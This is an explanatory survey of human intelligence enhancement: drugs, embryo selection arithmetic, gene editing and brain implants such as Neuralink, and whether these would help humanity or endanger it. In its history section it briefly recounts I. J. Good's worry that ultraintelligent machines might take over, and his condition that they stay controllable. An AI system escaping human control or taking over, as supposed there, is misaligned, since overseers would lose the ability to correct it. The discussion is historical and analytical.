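# Would greater human intelligence, including by merging with AI, let humanity aim higher or put it in more danger?

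## The question and what must be known to answer it

Intelligence enhancement is any method that makes living or future people more intelligent than they would otherwise be. Proposed methods include drugs, choosing among IVF embryos by genetic prediction (embryo selection), and joining human minds to artificial intelligence (AI). Scientists and philosophers have argued for about a century over whether humanity should want it. One side expects more intelligent people to solve problems that people today can't, set larger goals and keep progress going. The other side expects more intelligence to bring danger along with power, and points to nuclear weapons, which were designed by some of the most capable people of the twentieth century.

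The two sides often start from the same facts. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a map of the reasoning behind people's opinions on AI risk, records five speakers who expect superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human minds in almost every field, to rescue humanity from existential threats, including nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens. Part of their remedy is AI that augments human intelligence. A pessimist could accept their whole list of threats and point out that it took intelligent people to create those weapons and pathogens.

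One person can also hold both views. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) argues that human intelligence amplification (HIA), another name for enhancement, would lower the risk from advanced AI. It responds to several people who worried that more smart people would mean more people building AI with the wrong aims. *HIA and X-risk part 2*, by the same author, collects every reason the author could think of for that worry.

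### What the words mean

Intelligence here means the ability to solve problems that are limited by thinking rather than by strength, money or time. Finding a treatment for a disease nobody understands is such a problem, but delivering a known vaccine to a billion people mostly isn't.

IQ tests measure part of this ability. Psychologists scale the scores so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 15. The scores roughly follow a normal distribution, the bell-shaped curve on which most people sit near the middle and numbers fall away ever faster toward the ends. About 68% of people score between 85 and 115, and about 95% between 70 and 130. Subtracting 100 from a score and dividing by 15 gives its distance from the average in standard deviations, and the curve then gives its rarity:

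| IQ | Standard deviations above average | People at or above this level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 115 | 1 | 1 in 6 |
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 |
| 145 | 3 | 1 in 740 |
| 150 | 3.3 | 1 in 2,300 |
| 160 | 4 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 205 | 7 | about 1 in a trillion |

Because the curve falls steeply, a modest change in the average has a large effect at the top. If everyone gained 15 points and the spread stayed the same, 17 times as many people would score above 145, and more than 40 times as many above 160. Both sides of the argument can use this, because a few very able people make many of the important discoveries, and a few may also be enough to do great harm.

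Strong enhancement means a gain of roughly 30 to 50 IQ points, enough to take an average person to or toward the level of a rare genius. Some advocates want far more. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* sets the target at seven standard deviations above the mean, an IQ of 205, because it holds that making AI safe will require philosophical work that no one now alive could do in the few decades available. No test can measure an IQ that high, since test makers calibrate scores on samples of thousands of people and would need trillions, so the figure is best read as meaning smarter than anyone who has ever lived.

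Merging with AI comes in three grades. At the lowest, people use AI closely every day, but their brains are unchanged. The next is a brain–computer interface, a device that reads signals from the brain or sends signals into it. The last is copying a mind into a computer, which nobody can do. *AI as IA* (2025) distinguishes AI as a useful tool from applications that alter a person's own cognitive functioning, and calls only the latter "enhancement". Someone may solve far more problems with a good AI assistant and be no more intelligent without it, so any claim about the lowest grade has to specify whether it concerns the person alone or the person with the assistant.

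An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Stagnation is a long or permanent halt in scientific, technological and economic progress. The two overlap because a permanent halt would forfeit most of that potential even if nobody died. Leaving human intelligence where it is therefore carries its own risk, and the size of that risk is part of the dispute.

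"Aiming higher" means pursuing goals that humanity cannot reach today, that would matter to people generally, and that depend at least partly on thinking. Ending ageing qualifies, since biologists do not know how to stop the body's decline, however much money they spend. Settling space depends on both thinking and money. Engineers must work out how to build life support that runs for decades without resupply, but lifting people and materials off the Earth will cost a great deal however clever they are. Making superintelligence safe depends almost entirely on thinking. It requires alignment, which means making an AI's aims match what its makers or humanity want, and unlike the other two goals, it has a deadline. More intelligent people might also conceive of goals that nobody has yet named, though that benefit is hard to estimate.

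### From Daedalus to the singularity

The modern argument began in Cambridge on 4 February 1923, when the biochemist J. B. S. Haldane read a paper to a society called the Heretics. The published version, *Daedalus; or, Science and the future* (Haldane, 1924), presents his forecast as an essay by a "rather stupid undergraduate" 150 years in the future. In the essay, scientists learn to grow babies outside the body in 1951, and most countries then breed each generation from a small, selected group of men and women. Each generation improves on the last, with more first-class music and fewer convictions for theft. Selective breeding was the programme of the eugenics movement of Haldane's day, although the imaginary student considers that movement's biology crude and records the hatred it aroused.

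Haldane, who had fought in the First World War, himself raised the obvious objection that man armed with science is "like a baby with a box of matches". He replied that applied science magnifies an evil until ordinary people can no longer bear it and put an end to it. He thought the First World War had magnified the evil of war in this way, pushing states toward the League of Nations. He conceded that ending war might take "another world-war or two", and that such a war might set back world government by a couple of thousand years. He found the prospect hopeful only "if mankind can adjust its morality to its powers".

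The philosopher Bertrand Russell doubted that it would. In *Icarus or The Future of Science*, Russell (1924) agreed that eugenics might greatly raise average intelligence, but he expected governments to begin by sterilizing people they judged mentally deficient and eventually to count opposition to the government as proof of deficiency. If breeders could later increase chosen types, they would increase "the type desired by the average official". His general argument was that science gives people more power to get what they want without changing what they want. Dogs overeat because their wolf ancestors needed a fierce hunger, and humans fight too much because they inherited instincts of rivalry from an older world. If people were rational, Russell wrote, intelligence would be enough to make the world "almost a paradise". He also considered what philosophers now call moral enhancement, making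 people kinder by biological means. He thought that physiologists who were not already kind would not bother to inject rulers with benevolence, and would sooner get rich by injecting ferocity into army recruits.

Haldane and Russell disagreed less than their titles suggest. Both thought that power without better morals would end badly. Haldane expected the danger to force people to improve morally, whereas Russell's only solid hope was that one country, perhaps the United States, would dominate the world and slowly turn into a world government. He was not certain that this would be better than collapse. Russell's case is strongest against enhancement that a state controls, and weaker where parents or patients choose for themselves. The whole case assumes that a gain in intelligence leaves the passions unchanged, which evidence could disprove.

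Douglas Engelbart, an engineer, proposed using computers to make people more effective without changing their brains. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962), a report for the US Air Force's research office, he argued that population and output were growing fast, but the complexity of human problems was growing faster. He thought native intelligence was unlikely to be what limited people's effectiveness. He saw the limits in their tools, language, methods and training, and wanted to improve all four as one system. For example, an architect could design a building on a screen while a computer worked out when the windows would dazzle drivers on the road above. Engelbart planned to make the quickest gains first and use them to achieve the next ones, starting with tools for computer programmers. If he was right, raising IQ is the wrong goal, or at least the wrong one to start with.

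The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked on codebreaking with Alan Turing, applied the same feedback loop to machines. His paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined such a machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good opened the paper by declaring that human survival depended on building the machine early. He added the condition that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that later writers usually omit this condition. Barrat also found a biographical note from 1998 in which Good,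 by then in his eighties, suspected that "survival" should read "extinction". Good now thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, asked whether people could take part in the intelligence explosion instead of watching it. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) lists four routes to greater-than-human intelligence. Two of them involve enhancing people, either by improving the intellect biologically or through computer interfaces so intimate that their users would count as superhuman. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030, a window with four years left. He thought amplifying people would be easier than building a mind from nothing, because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. He had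 hoped it would also be clearly safer, but he gave up that hope by the end of the essay, because human instincts come from millions of years of deadly competition and a mind without that history might be more benign. One reader of his draft warned that amplified individuals would form "a rather sinister elite". Vinge did not find the alternative comfortable either. If the breakthrough never came, he expected an apparent golden age that would also be the end of progress.

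Good and Vinge both began hopeful and ended in doubt, partly because Good worried about competition between states and Vinge about competition between individuals. That two men changed their minds proves little, but their concern about competition applies to biological enhancement and to merging with AI as much as to machines.

### Four judgements

Someone who wants to decide between these positions has to make four judgements.

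1. How much intelligence can anyone add, and by when? A reader's comment on *New cause area*, a 2026 post in favour of enhancement, observes that an enhanced child born today would not be a working researcher for 20 to 25 years. That is too late if artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most kinds of human thinking, arrives within fifteen. The post itself has an answer. Even a forecast with a median under fifteen years leaves some chance that AGI comes much later, so having strongly enhanced people in 40 years instead of 50 might still cut existential risk by, in the author's words, "like a percentage point or something". *New cause area* concedes that some of the assumptions behind this figure are questionable.

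2. What would people gain? This depends on how far thinking is what holds a goal back. Where money, slow experiments or political quarrels are the obstacle, extra intelligence helps only to the extent that it finds ways around them.

3. What would become more dangerous? The candidates include new weapons, a larger number of people able to make them, rulers with better means of control, and faster work on AI that nobody knows how to align. Russell's question about who holds the power, and what they want, belongs here.

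4. Which grows faster, the gain or the danger? Most participants grant that enhancement would bring some of each, so the sign of the answer turns on the comparison. It also turns on whether the danger piles up for as long as a situation lasts (a state risk) or belongs to a single transition (a step risk), and on whether an objector would accept the reversal test of the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord by saying if less intelligence would be an improvement.

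The same increase in intelligence can be both beneficial and dangerous. Suppose, using invented numbers, that enhancement produces biologists who understand infection much better than anyone does now, and that their treatments save 2 million lives a year. Their knowledge also makes it easier to build a pathogen, which raises the yearly chance of an engineered epidemic that kills 500 million people from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000. That adds 1 million expected deaths a year (2 in 1,000 times 500 million), so the change still saves a million lives a year on balance, even though the world is more dangerous. If the chance rose to 6 in 1,000 instead, the added expected deaths would be 2.5 million a year, and the same medical advance would be a net loss of half a million lives a year. The break-even point is a rise of 4 in 1,000, a difference that no one could measure directly. Even if the yearly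 chance were 6 in 1,000, there would be a 94% chance of ten years passing without such an epidemic, and during those years people would see only the 2 million lives saved each year.

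## How much biological enhancement could add, and when

No biological method available in 2026 can turn an average person into a genius. Parents can buy one method, embryo selection, which probably adds a few IQ points. Children selected this way now will start work around 2050. Methods that might add 50 points depend on laboratory techniques that don't yet work in humans.

### Drugs, training and schooling

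Drugs and brain training would be the quickest ways to raise intelligence, because adults could use them at once, but there is little reason to expect much from them. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* dismisses both in one word, "weaksauce", and cites no trials. It does give a general reason for pessimism, which it calls Algernon's law. If a simple change to the brain made people more intelligent without any drawback, evolution would probably have made it already, since intelligence presumably helped our ancestors survive and have children. A pill that works should therefore have some drawback, or do something that evolution couldn't.

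Benson-Tilsen lists several ways around this. For instance, a brain that burned more energy was a handicap when food was scarce, but the extra energy use hardly matters now. So the law is a reason to expect small effects from drugs, but it can't replace trials. Developing mild enhancers also poses a practical difficulty, described in *faq why not develop weak human intelligence amplification*. Anyone looking for one first needs a good reason to think that a method raises general intelligence at all, and a method that passes this test could probably be developed into a strong enhancer.

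The evidence for schooling is better. In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, the geneticist Sasha Gusev cites several studies, some using genetic data, in which more education raised IQ. Countries where many children miss school could gain a lot this way. Schooling is probably like ending lead poisoning, which Benson-Tilsen says is well worth doing but won't greatly raise the level of the most intelligent people.

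### The arithmetic of embryo selection

In embryo selection, an IVF clinic fertilizes several eggs, takes a few cells from each embryo and reads their DNA. It then calculates a polygenic score for each embryo by adding up thousands of genetic variants, each weighted by how strongly it correlated with intelligence test results in earlier studies of adults. The clinic then implants the embryo with the highest score. Selection doesn't alter any DNA, so the couple could have had the same child without it.

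The expected IQ gain from choosing the embryo with the highest predicted score is the standard deviation of predicted scores among siblings, multiplied by the number of standard deviations by which the best of *n* random draws exceeds the mean on average. For a normal distribution, that number is 1.16 for 5 draws, 1.54 for 10 and 2.51 for 100. If a predictor explains a share R² of the variance in IQ, its predictions for the whole population have a standard deviation of 15 × √R². Only about half of genetic variance lies between siblings, so the standard deviation among one couple's embryos is 15 × √(R²/2). For a predictor that explains 10% of variance, this is about 3.4 points, and choosing the best of 10 embryos gains about 5 points.

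| Share of IQ variance explained | Spread among siblings | Gain, best of 5 | Gain, best of 10 | Gain, best of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.7 | 5.9 |
| 10% | 3.4 | 3.9 | 5.2 | 8.4 |
| 14% | 4.0 | 4.6 | 6.1 | 10.0 |
| 19% | 4.6 | 5.4 | 7.1 | 11.6 |
| 33% | 6.1 | 7.1 | 9.4 | 15.3 |
| 50% | 7.5 | 8.7 | 11.5 | 18.8 |

Better genetic prediction and more embryos both have diminishing returns. Doubling the variance explained raises the gain by about 40%, and going from 10 embryos to 100 raises it by about 60%.

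The bottom row corresponds to the best-known early estimate, from Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), which used a spread of 7.5 points. That gives a gain of 11.5 points from selecting among ten embryos. By the formula above, a predictor would have to explain half of all variance in IQ to produce that spread, and no firm yet reports one close to that. Even with that spread, Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection on its own to have "significant (but likely not drastic)" effects over the next 50 years. They thought large effects would need either many generations of selection or eggs and sperm grown from stem cells.

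In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, the independent researcher Gwern Branwen repeated the calculation with 2016 data. Branwen estimated that predictors based on common genetic variants could explain at most about 33% of the variance in intelligence, enough to gain about 9 IQ points by selecting from ten embryos. The best predictor available in 2016 would add about 3. Real IVF patients typically have only about five embryos, and the highest-scoring ones may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. After accounting for these limits, Branwen calculated expected gains of 0.4 and 0.7 points for two groups of real patients.

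### What firms promise and what geneticists reply

Genomic Prediction, an American company, announced the first baby from polygenic selection in 2021. It screened for disease and refused to predict intelligence. Two competitors began offering IQ predictions for embryos in the summer of 2025, according to *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, an industry survey on the blog Astral Codex Ten whose author discloses conflicts of interest. Nucleus Genomics was the first of the two, and Herasight launched its predictor about a month later. Herasight said that using it to choose among five embryos would add about 6 IQ points.

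Nucleus published a newer model in September 2026. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports a headline figure of 14.3 points, the difference between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. But parents who don't test would get an average embryo, not the lowest-scoring one, so the gain from testing is half as large, about 7.2 points by Nucleus's own estimate. Both numbers are almost exactly what the formula gives for a predictor that explains 19% of variance, the accuracy Nucleus reports from about 40,000 siblings in UK Biobank, a British health database. The company's arithmetic is fine, but the actual gain depends on whether the 19% is right and whether it carries over to embryos.

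Gusev cites a large study of siblings that estimated that common variants can explain at most 14% of IQ variance within families. That would cap the gain from selecting among ten embryos at about 6 IQ points, however many people future studies include. The best published genetic score when Gusev wrote explained 4.9% of that variance, which would give a gain of about 3.5 points.

Part of the gap between Gusev's 14% and Nucleus's 19% may come from how researchers measure intelligence. UK Biobank's reasoning test has 13 questions and takes a few minutes. When people take it twice, their two scores correlate at only about 0.6, and this noise hides some of the link between genes and ability. If the 14% came from tests about as noisy as that, the cap for true ability would be nearer 23%, or a gain of about 8 points from selecting among ten embryos. On these figures, the disagreement between the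 sceptics and the firms covers a range of roughly 3 to 8 points.

Family background can inflate the numbers because some variants predict high test scores partly by being common in families with educated or well-off parents. That doesn't help in choosing between embryos of the same couple. In *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence, Cognitive Abilities*, Lin, Procopio and colleagues at King's College London compared siblings with unrelated people and found that about half of the polygenic scores' predictive power came from differences between families. A firm that tests its predictor only on unrelated people will therefore promise too much. Nucleus used siblings, and Herasight has publicly criticized Genomic Prediction for not doing so.

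Professional bodies are more opposed to polygenic embryo screening than this arithmetic would suggest. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM) said in *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2025) that clinics should not offer it even for disease, because nobody has shown that it works or is safe. ASRM also ruled selection for intelligence outside the scope of reproductive medicine. In September 2026 the National Advertising Division, the US advertising industry's own watchdog, found that Nucleus had not shown it could tell which embryo would have the highest IQ as an adult, and recommended that the company change or drop some of its claims. Nucleus said it would appeal.

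A polygenic score adds up thousands of tiny genetic effects, so it doesn't need major genetic markers. Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* objects, correctly, that intelligence has no such markers, but the small size of the gain is a much better objection.

### Predicted gains and side effects

These gains are predictions, though people who discuss them often treat them as achieved. Nucleus launched its embryo service in June 2025, so the first children born through it are infants, and no study has followed such children to an age when IQ tests mean much. The closest thing to a test is a 2019 study by Karavani and colleagues, summarized by Gusev, which checked the theory against data from large families whose children had already been born. The theory held up, and the gains were small.

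Even if Nucleus's model is exactly as accurate as the company reports, its score misses many of the reasons siblings differ, and these typically produce a spread of 10 or 11 points. By a rough calculation, the top-ranked of ten embryos would outscore a randomly picked sibling only about 70% of the time. IVF losses would also shrink the gain, from 7 points to 1 or 2 if they took the same fraction as in Branwen's model, though young and fertile couples should lose less. The scores also work less well outside the European populations that supplied most of the data. Herasight itself reports that choosing among five embryos cuts diabetes risk by 47% for a European family and 29% for an African one.

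Gusev compares the 6-point gain with the 8 points by which one person's score typically changes on a retest a month later. The comparison is useful for judging the gain for a single child but misleading for a population, because random error averages out over many people and a real gain does not.

Another error is to ignore effects on other traits. Many genetic variants influence several traits, so selecting for one shifts others. Gusev cites genetic correlations between IQ and autism (0.21), anorexia (0.06) and conscientiousness (−0.25). He also calculates that choosing the best of ten embryos for educational attainment would raise the risk of bipolar disorder by about 40%. If 1 person in 100 develops it, that means about 4 extra cases per 1,000 children.

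*Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* replies that parents whose child naturally turned out brilliant would not be dismayed by a slightly higher risk of anorexia, and that selection only picks from the same natural variation. This is a good answer for a gain of 5 IQ points but a weaker one for a gain of 50, because the side effects grow along with the intended effect. If genes for intelligence and genes for conscientiousness have a correlation of −0.25, an embryo four standard deviations above average on the first will, on average, be about one standard deviation below average on the second. Selecting on many traits together, as Branwen recommends, can remedy this, but only for traits that someone has measured and thought to include.

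### Hundreds of embryos, and generations in the laboratory

The number of eggs is the tightest limit on ordinary embryo selection. Biologists hope to get around it by turning skin cells into stem cells and the stem cells into eggs, a technique called in vitro gametogenesis. A couple could then choose among hundreds of embryos. Branwen guessed that this would gain 15 to 30 points in practice. With a predictor that explains 19% of variance, the formula gives about 14 points for the best of 500, so the upper half of that range would need better predictors as well as more eggs. Branwen estimated that the technique was more than five years away. Five years have since passed, and in SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*, Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight still describes lab-made eggs as a priority for the field rather than something clinics can use.

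Once scientists can make both eggs and sperm from stem cells, they can repeat the selection without waiting for anyone to grow up. In this process, called iterated embryo selection, they would choose the best embryos, turn cells from them into new eggs and sperm, combine those into new embryos and choose again. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI-safety group where Shulman had worked, says in its announcement *New Paper* that it first described the idea in 2009. Ten rounds at 5 points each would add 50 points, but each round would probably add less than the last as the useful variation ran out. Branwen guessed at a cost of $1 million to $100 million and a wait of more than ten years. The embryos might hardly resemble the original donors, and crossing them back with the parents' own cells would undo most of the gain.

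Benson-Tilsen reaches a similar figure with a shorter calculation. Some existing genetic scores explain at least one ninth of the variance in IQ, which corresponds to a correlation of at least one third. At a correlation of one third, raising the score by ten standard deviations should raise IQ by 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* suggests that one version of the technique could do this in a few months, for very roughly $100,000 per genome.

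This calculation has two weak points. First, if half of the variance that the score explains reflects family background, as the King's College results suggest it might, the correlation drops to about 0.24 and the gain to about 36 points, which would still be strong enhancement. The second is harder to quantify: the calculation extrapolates far beyond the available data. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult 'polygenic g scores'* found that prediction was linear across the observed range, and that people three standard deviations above average on the score were one to two standard deviations above average in adult cognitive and educational outcomes. Nobody has observed a person ten standard deviations above average. The relationship may not stay linear that far out, or such a genome may cause problems that no study of living people could reveal.

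The difficulty of making a healthy embryo holds all of this back. Eggs and sperm carry chemical marks on their DNA that control which genes switch on during development. Cells that have spent months in a dish may carry the wrong marks, and scientists don't fully understand what the right ones are or how to restore them. Benson-Tilsen calls this the main bottleneck and considers the question of which genomes to aim for "already solved well enough".

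### Editing genes

Gene editing changes the DNA itself, so it isn't limited to the variants the parents carry. *embryo editing*, a set of notes on the same website as Branwen's study, calculates the gain from a single edit. The largest effect in one study of reasoning ability was about half an IQ point, as much as embryo selection was then likely to add after IVF losses. Unlike selection, editing can be repeated, and sixty edits of that size would add 30 points if the embryo carried the worse version at every site. Most variants have smaller effects, so a 30-point gain would take hundreds of edits.

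Each of those edits would also have to change the right variant. Neighbouring stretches of DNA tend to be inherited together, so a variant may predict intelligence only because it sits beside one that affects it. Selection works either way, because the chosen embryo carries the whole stretch, but editing only the predictive variant would have no effect on intelligence. Every edit also risks damaging DNA elsewhere in the genome. Anomaly thinks that making many edits at once "may be quite a few years away". Herasight sells embryo selection, so it has a commercial interest in that judgement, but Branwen, who has no embryo tests to sell, listed the same obstacles.

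Editing the brain cells of adults would avoid the wait for a child to grow up. Benson-Tilsen optimistically estimates that it could add at most two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. Genes have much of their effect on intelligence while the brain is forming, so an adult would get only part of the benefit. Many cells would never receive the edits, and nobody has a good way of delivering them throughout a living brain.

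### What a higher average would do at the top

If everyone's IQ rose by 10 points and the spread stayed the same, the share of people above 145 would rise sevenfold, from about 0.13% to 1%. The industry uses this effect in its sales pitches. *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* (Martschenko and Trejo, 2026) quotes Steve Hsu, a physicist who co-founded Genomic Prediction, on the appeal of a child with a "three times higher chance of getting admitted to MIT". If admission required only an IQ of 145, a gain of 5 points would nearly triple the chance, from 0.13% to 0.38%, but more than 99 out of 100 children selected in this way would still not qualify.

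Embryo selection cannot raise everyone's score, because only 2 to 3% of American babies, about 90,000 of the 3.6 million born each year, come from IVF. If every one of them gained 5 points, which is generous, about 345 would score above 145 instead of about 120. That would add some 225 such people to the nearly 5,000 born each year anyway, an increase of less than 5% that would be hard to detect in the output of science. A society would need far wider use of IVF, or a far stronger method, before the sevenfold figure became relevant.

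### The wait, and whether anything is faster

A child born in 2027 would be a working researcher around 2050, after school, university and a doctorate. Stronger methods would produce researchers later. If iterated selection produced its first healthy babies in 2037, they would begin research around 2060, and there would be few of them. Caution could add another generation, since no one can know whether such children grow up healthy until the first ones have grown up.

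Benson-Tilsen accepts this delay, saying in the overview that there is probably enough time before advanced AI arrives, and writes of changing the genomes of future children, "This is the way that will work". In its announcement, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute came close to agreeing on the method. It suggested that iterated selection might be the only technique, apart from copying a brain into a computer, with effects large enough to change the prospects for safe AI, though it was unsure whether the change would be for the better.

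People who expect AI much sooner have a reason to look for something that works on adults. Besides editing, *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* considers chemical signals that might reopen a childlike capacity to learn, and transplants of a hundred million or more new neurons. Adults, unlike a future child, could consent to these. The evidence is thin. Researchers have tried small transplants of neurons to treat brain damage, and clumps of human brain tissue grown in a dish have formed connections with the brains of mice, but neither result is a gain in intelligence. Benson-Tilsen admits not having looked into the chemical signals enough to know if the idea makes sense. On present evidence, a plan that requires much more intelligent people before 2050 can't rely on genetics, and would have to depend on an unproven treatment for adults or on joining their minds to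 machines.

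## What joining human minds to AI would add

Adults can already join their thinking to AI in two ways. Many type or talk to it all day, and a small number of paralysed people control computers through brain implants. The implants restore abilities that patients lost to injury or disease. A healthy person would probably gain little from an implant beyond what speech and a screen already provide, because people seem to decide what to say not much faster than they say it.

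### From electrodes to output

Neurons signal to each other with brief electrical pulses. When someone tries to move a hand, many neurons in the motor cortex, the strip of brain that controls movement, change how often they send these pulses. They do this even if an injured spinal cord stops the message from reaching the muscles, so a device that picks up the pulses can bypass the injury.

Neuralink, the company Elon Musk founded in 2016, puts electrodes inside the brain. In *The Merge*, Vance describes the operation on the company's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, in January 2024. A surgeon removed a circle of skull, and a robot sewed very thin threads with electrodes on them into the motor cortex, beside the neurons. A device the size of a quarter then sent the neurons' signals wirelessly to a computer.

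Software called a decoder turns the signals into commands. To calibrate it, the user attempts known movements, such as following a dot on a screen, while the decoder learns which firing patterns go with each movement. One neuron might fire often when the user tries to move right and rarely when they try to move left. A single neuron is unreliable, but hundreds together give a good estimate of the intended movement many times a second. Speech decoders similarly detect attempted movements of the lips, tongue and throat, convert them to speech sounds, and use a language model to find the most likely words. Decoders can produce text or a synthetic voice, or move a cursor or robotic arm.

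The recorded signals drift from day to day, so users have had to recalibrate often. Neuralink has now trained a general model on data from more than 50,000 hours of implant use, and this cut calibration for some users from 10 minutes a day to 10 minutes a week, according to the Russian news report *Курсор научился «телепортироваться», скорость выше, чем у здоровых людей* (Jin, 2026).

These devices mostly read attempts to move or speak. Reading thoughts in general is harder, partly because the brain holds much that a person doesn't mean to express. Boxuan Jiang, a biomedical engineer, points out in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) that a word may be active in the brain because someone is about to say it, is reading it silently, or has decided to hold it back. An interface that sent the word in all three cases would be faster but much less useful.

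### What implants do for patients

Neuralink measures cursor control in bits per second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Ten such questions can identify one square on a grid of 1,024, so someone who clicks one correct square every second scores about 10 bits per second.

Neuralink (2024) reported that Arbaugh scored 4.6 in his first research session and later reached 8.0. People who can use their hands typically score 8 to 10 with a mouse, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). By October 2026 the record for an implant user was 11.32, which Neuralink says is higher than most people without a disability score. *Neuralink statistics*, compiled by the independent tracker ElonX, lists personal records for six users ranging from 4.93 to 10.39 as of January 2026.

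A brain implant that produces speech would help people who have lost their speech more than people who can already talk. In October 2026 Neuralink announced that a participant with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, had produced 75 words a minute in the first week of using its implant. The Chinese report *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (IT之家, 2026) gives an error rate of 5.8%, or about one word in 17, with a vocabulary of 125,000 words. This result comes from one person in a trial that plans to recruit about six people and mainly aims to measure safety.

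A team at the University of California, Davis has better evidence that an implant can work in ordinary life. Constantin (2026) reports in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* that the team's patient Casey Harrell, who also has ALS, used a speech implant independently at home for about two years with 99% accuracy and works full time. Physical control is advancing too. In July 2026, Neuralink showed a participant steering an electric wheelchair (钛媒体, *420亿估值背后*, 2026).

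The cursor record slightly exceeds what most healthy people manage with a mouse. But a healthy person also has two hands and a voice, and would give up little mouse speed by going without surgery. At 75 words a minute, the speech implant is less than half as fast as a narrator reading aloud at 160. That is still a gain for Harrell, who can barely communicate without it, but a healthy buyer can already talk for free, with no risk of infection or bleeding in the brain.

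According to the investment research firm Contrary Research, Neuralink intends to explore implants for healthy people once it has shown that they are safe. The company told investors in 2023 that it would have 38 users by the end of 2025, but ElonX counted 19. It is also unclear whether an implant would keep working for decades. Neuralink's competitor Paradromics (2026) has reported stable recordings in two sheep for more than four years.

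### Reading the brain without surgery

Healthy people would be more willing to wear a headband than to have brain surgery. The start-up Conduit is collecting brain recordings from outside the skull and training models to turn them into text. Naomi Bashkansky, a researcher who left OpenAI for Conduit in July 2026, expects people to talk to AI mainly by thought within a couple of years. In *Why I’m leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, Bashkansky (2026) imagines a user in 2027 looking at a chart for 10 seconds. The headband's software infers what the user wants and sends an AI agent a 22-word request to relabel the chart and describe each line.

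The evidence for this is a trend in how closely the text Conduit's model predicts matches the meaning of what the person actually wrote. Conduit says this similarity rises linearly with the logarithm of the hours of data, so going from 10,000 hours to 100,000 helps only as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Similarity of meaning is also a looser standard than the word errors that implant researchers count, so the two can't be compared directly.

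Subsense, another start-up, wants to send magnetic particles into the brain through the nose and control them with a cap. It is still experimenting on mice (Oreskovic, 2026, *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*).

### The argument from bandwidth

Musk wants implants in healthy people partly because he hopes merging will protect humanity from AI, and partly because he thinks people exchange information with machines too slowly. "You just can't communicate through your fingers," he has said. The argument is that an AI can read and write far faster than a person, so it spends most of its time waiting when the two work together, and a faster link between brain and computer would make the pair more capable.

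The weak step is the last one, and it fails differently for information going into the brain and information coming out.

Healthy people can already take in information very quickly. The nerve from one eye can carry something like 10 million to 100 million bits per second. Bostrom made this point in *Superintelligence*, which *SRG 4*, a reading-group guide, summarizes. He argued that implants carry serious health risks, that they would struggle to compete with the eyes and ears, and that the brain is probably limited by something other than how fast it receives information. He also doubted that anyone could download knowledge from one brain to another, because each brain stores concepts in its own way. A link between two brains would have to translate between them, which people can already do with language.

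Skills are even harder to copy. Jiang gives the example of a pianist, whose ability depends on the shape of the hands, the strength of the fingers and years of correcting errors by ear. The same pattern of brain activity would be wrong for someone with different hands. Jiang does leave open the possibility of writing facts directly into memory.

The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister think that fingers, despite appearances, are mostly not what limits how quickly people can convey information. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), they estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits per second whatever the activity. An expert typist, for instance, produces 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit of new information, so the typist conveys about 10 bits per second.

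Typing alone can't show whether the fingers or the mind limits the speed, but Zheng and Meister also looked at tasks in which people only take in information. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so this person absorbed 65 bits, or 11.8 bits per second, with little use of the hands. Solving the cube took only slightly longer than studying it, whereas it should have taken far longer if hands were much slower than minds.

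The table shows several of these rates alongside the implant results. The text figures assume five characters a word and 1 bit a character. Cursor scores measure something else, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Activity | Bits per second |
| --- | --- |
| Memorizing binary digits, record holder | 5 |
| Neuralink speech participant, 75 words a minute | 6 |
| Using a mouse, healthy people | 8–10 |
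| Expert typing | 10 |
| Neuralink cursor record | 11 |
| Narrated speech, 160 words a minute | 13 |
| Memorizing a deck of cards, record holder | 18 |

Zheng and Meister predicted that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and that he could just use a telephone instead of an implant. Implant speeds have fit the prediction so far, rising quickly from 4.6 to about 10 bits per second and then edging up to 11.32. But they only weakly confirm it, because users in the test must find a square before clicking it, so the test can't show whether they think faster than that.

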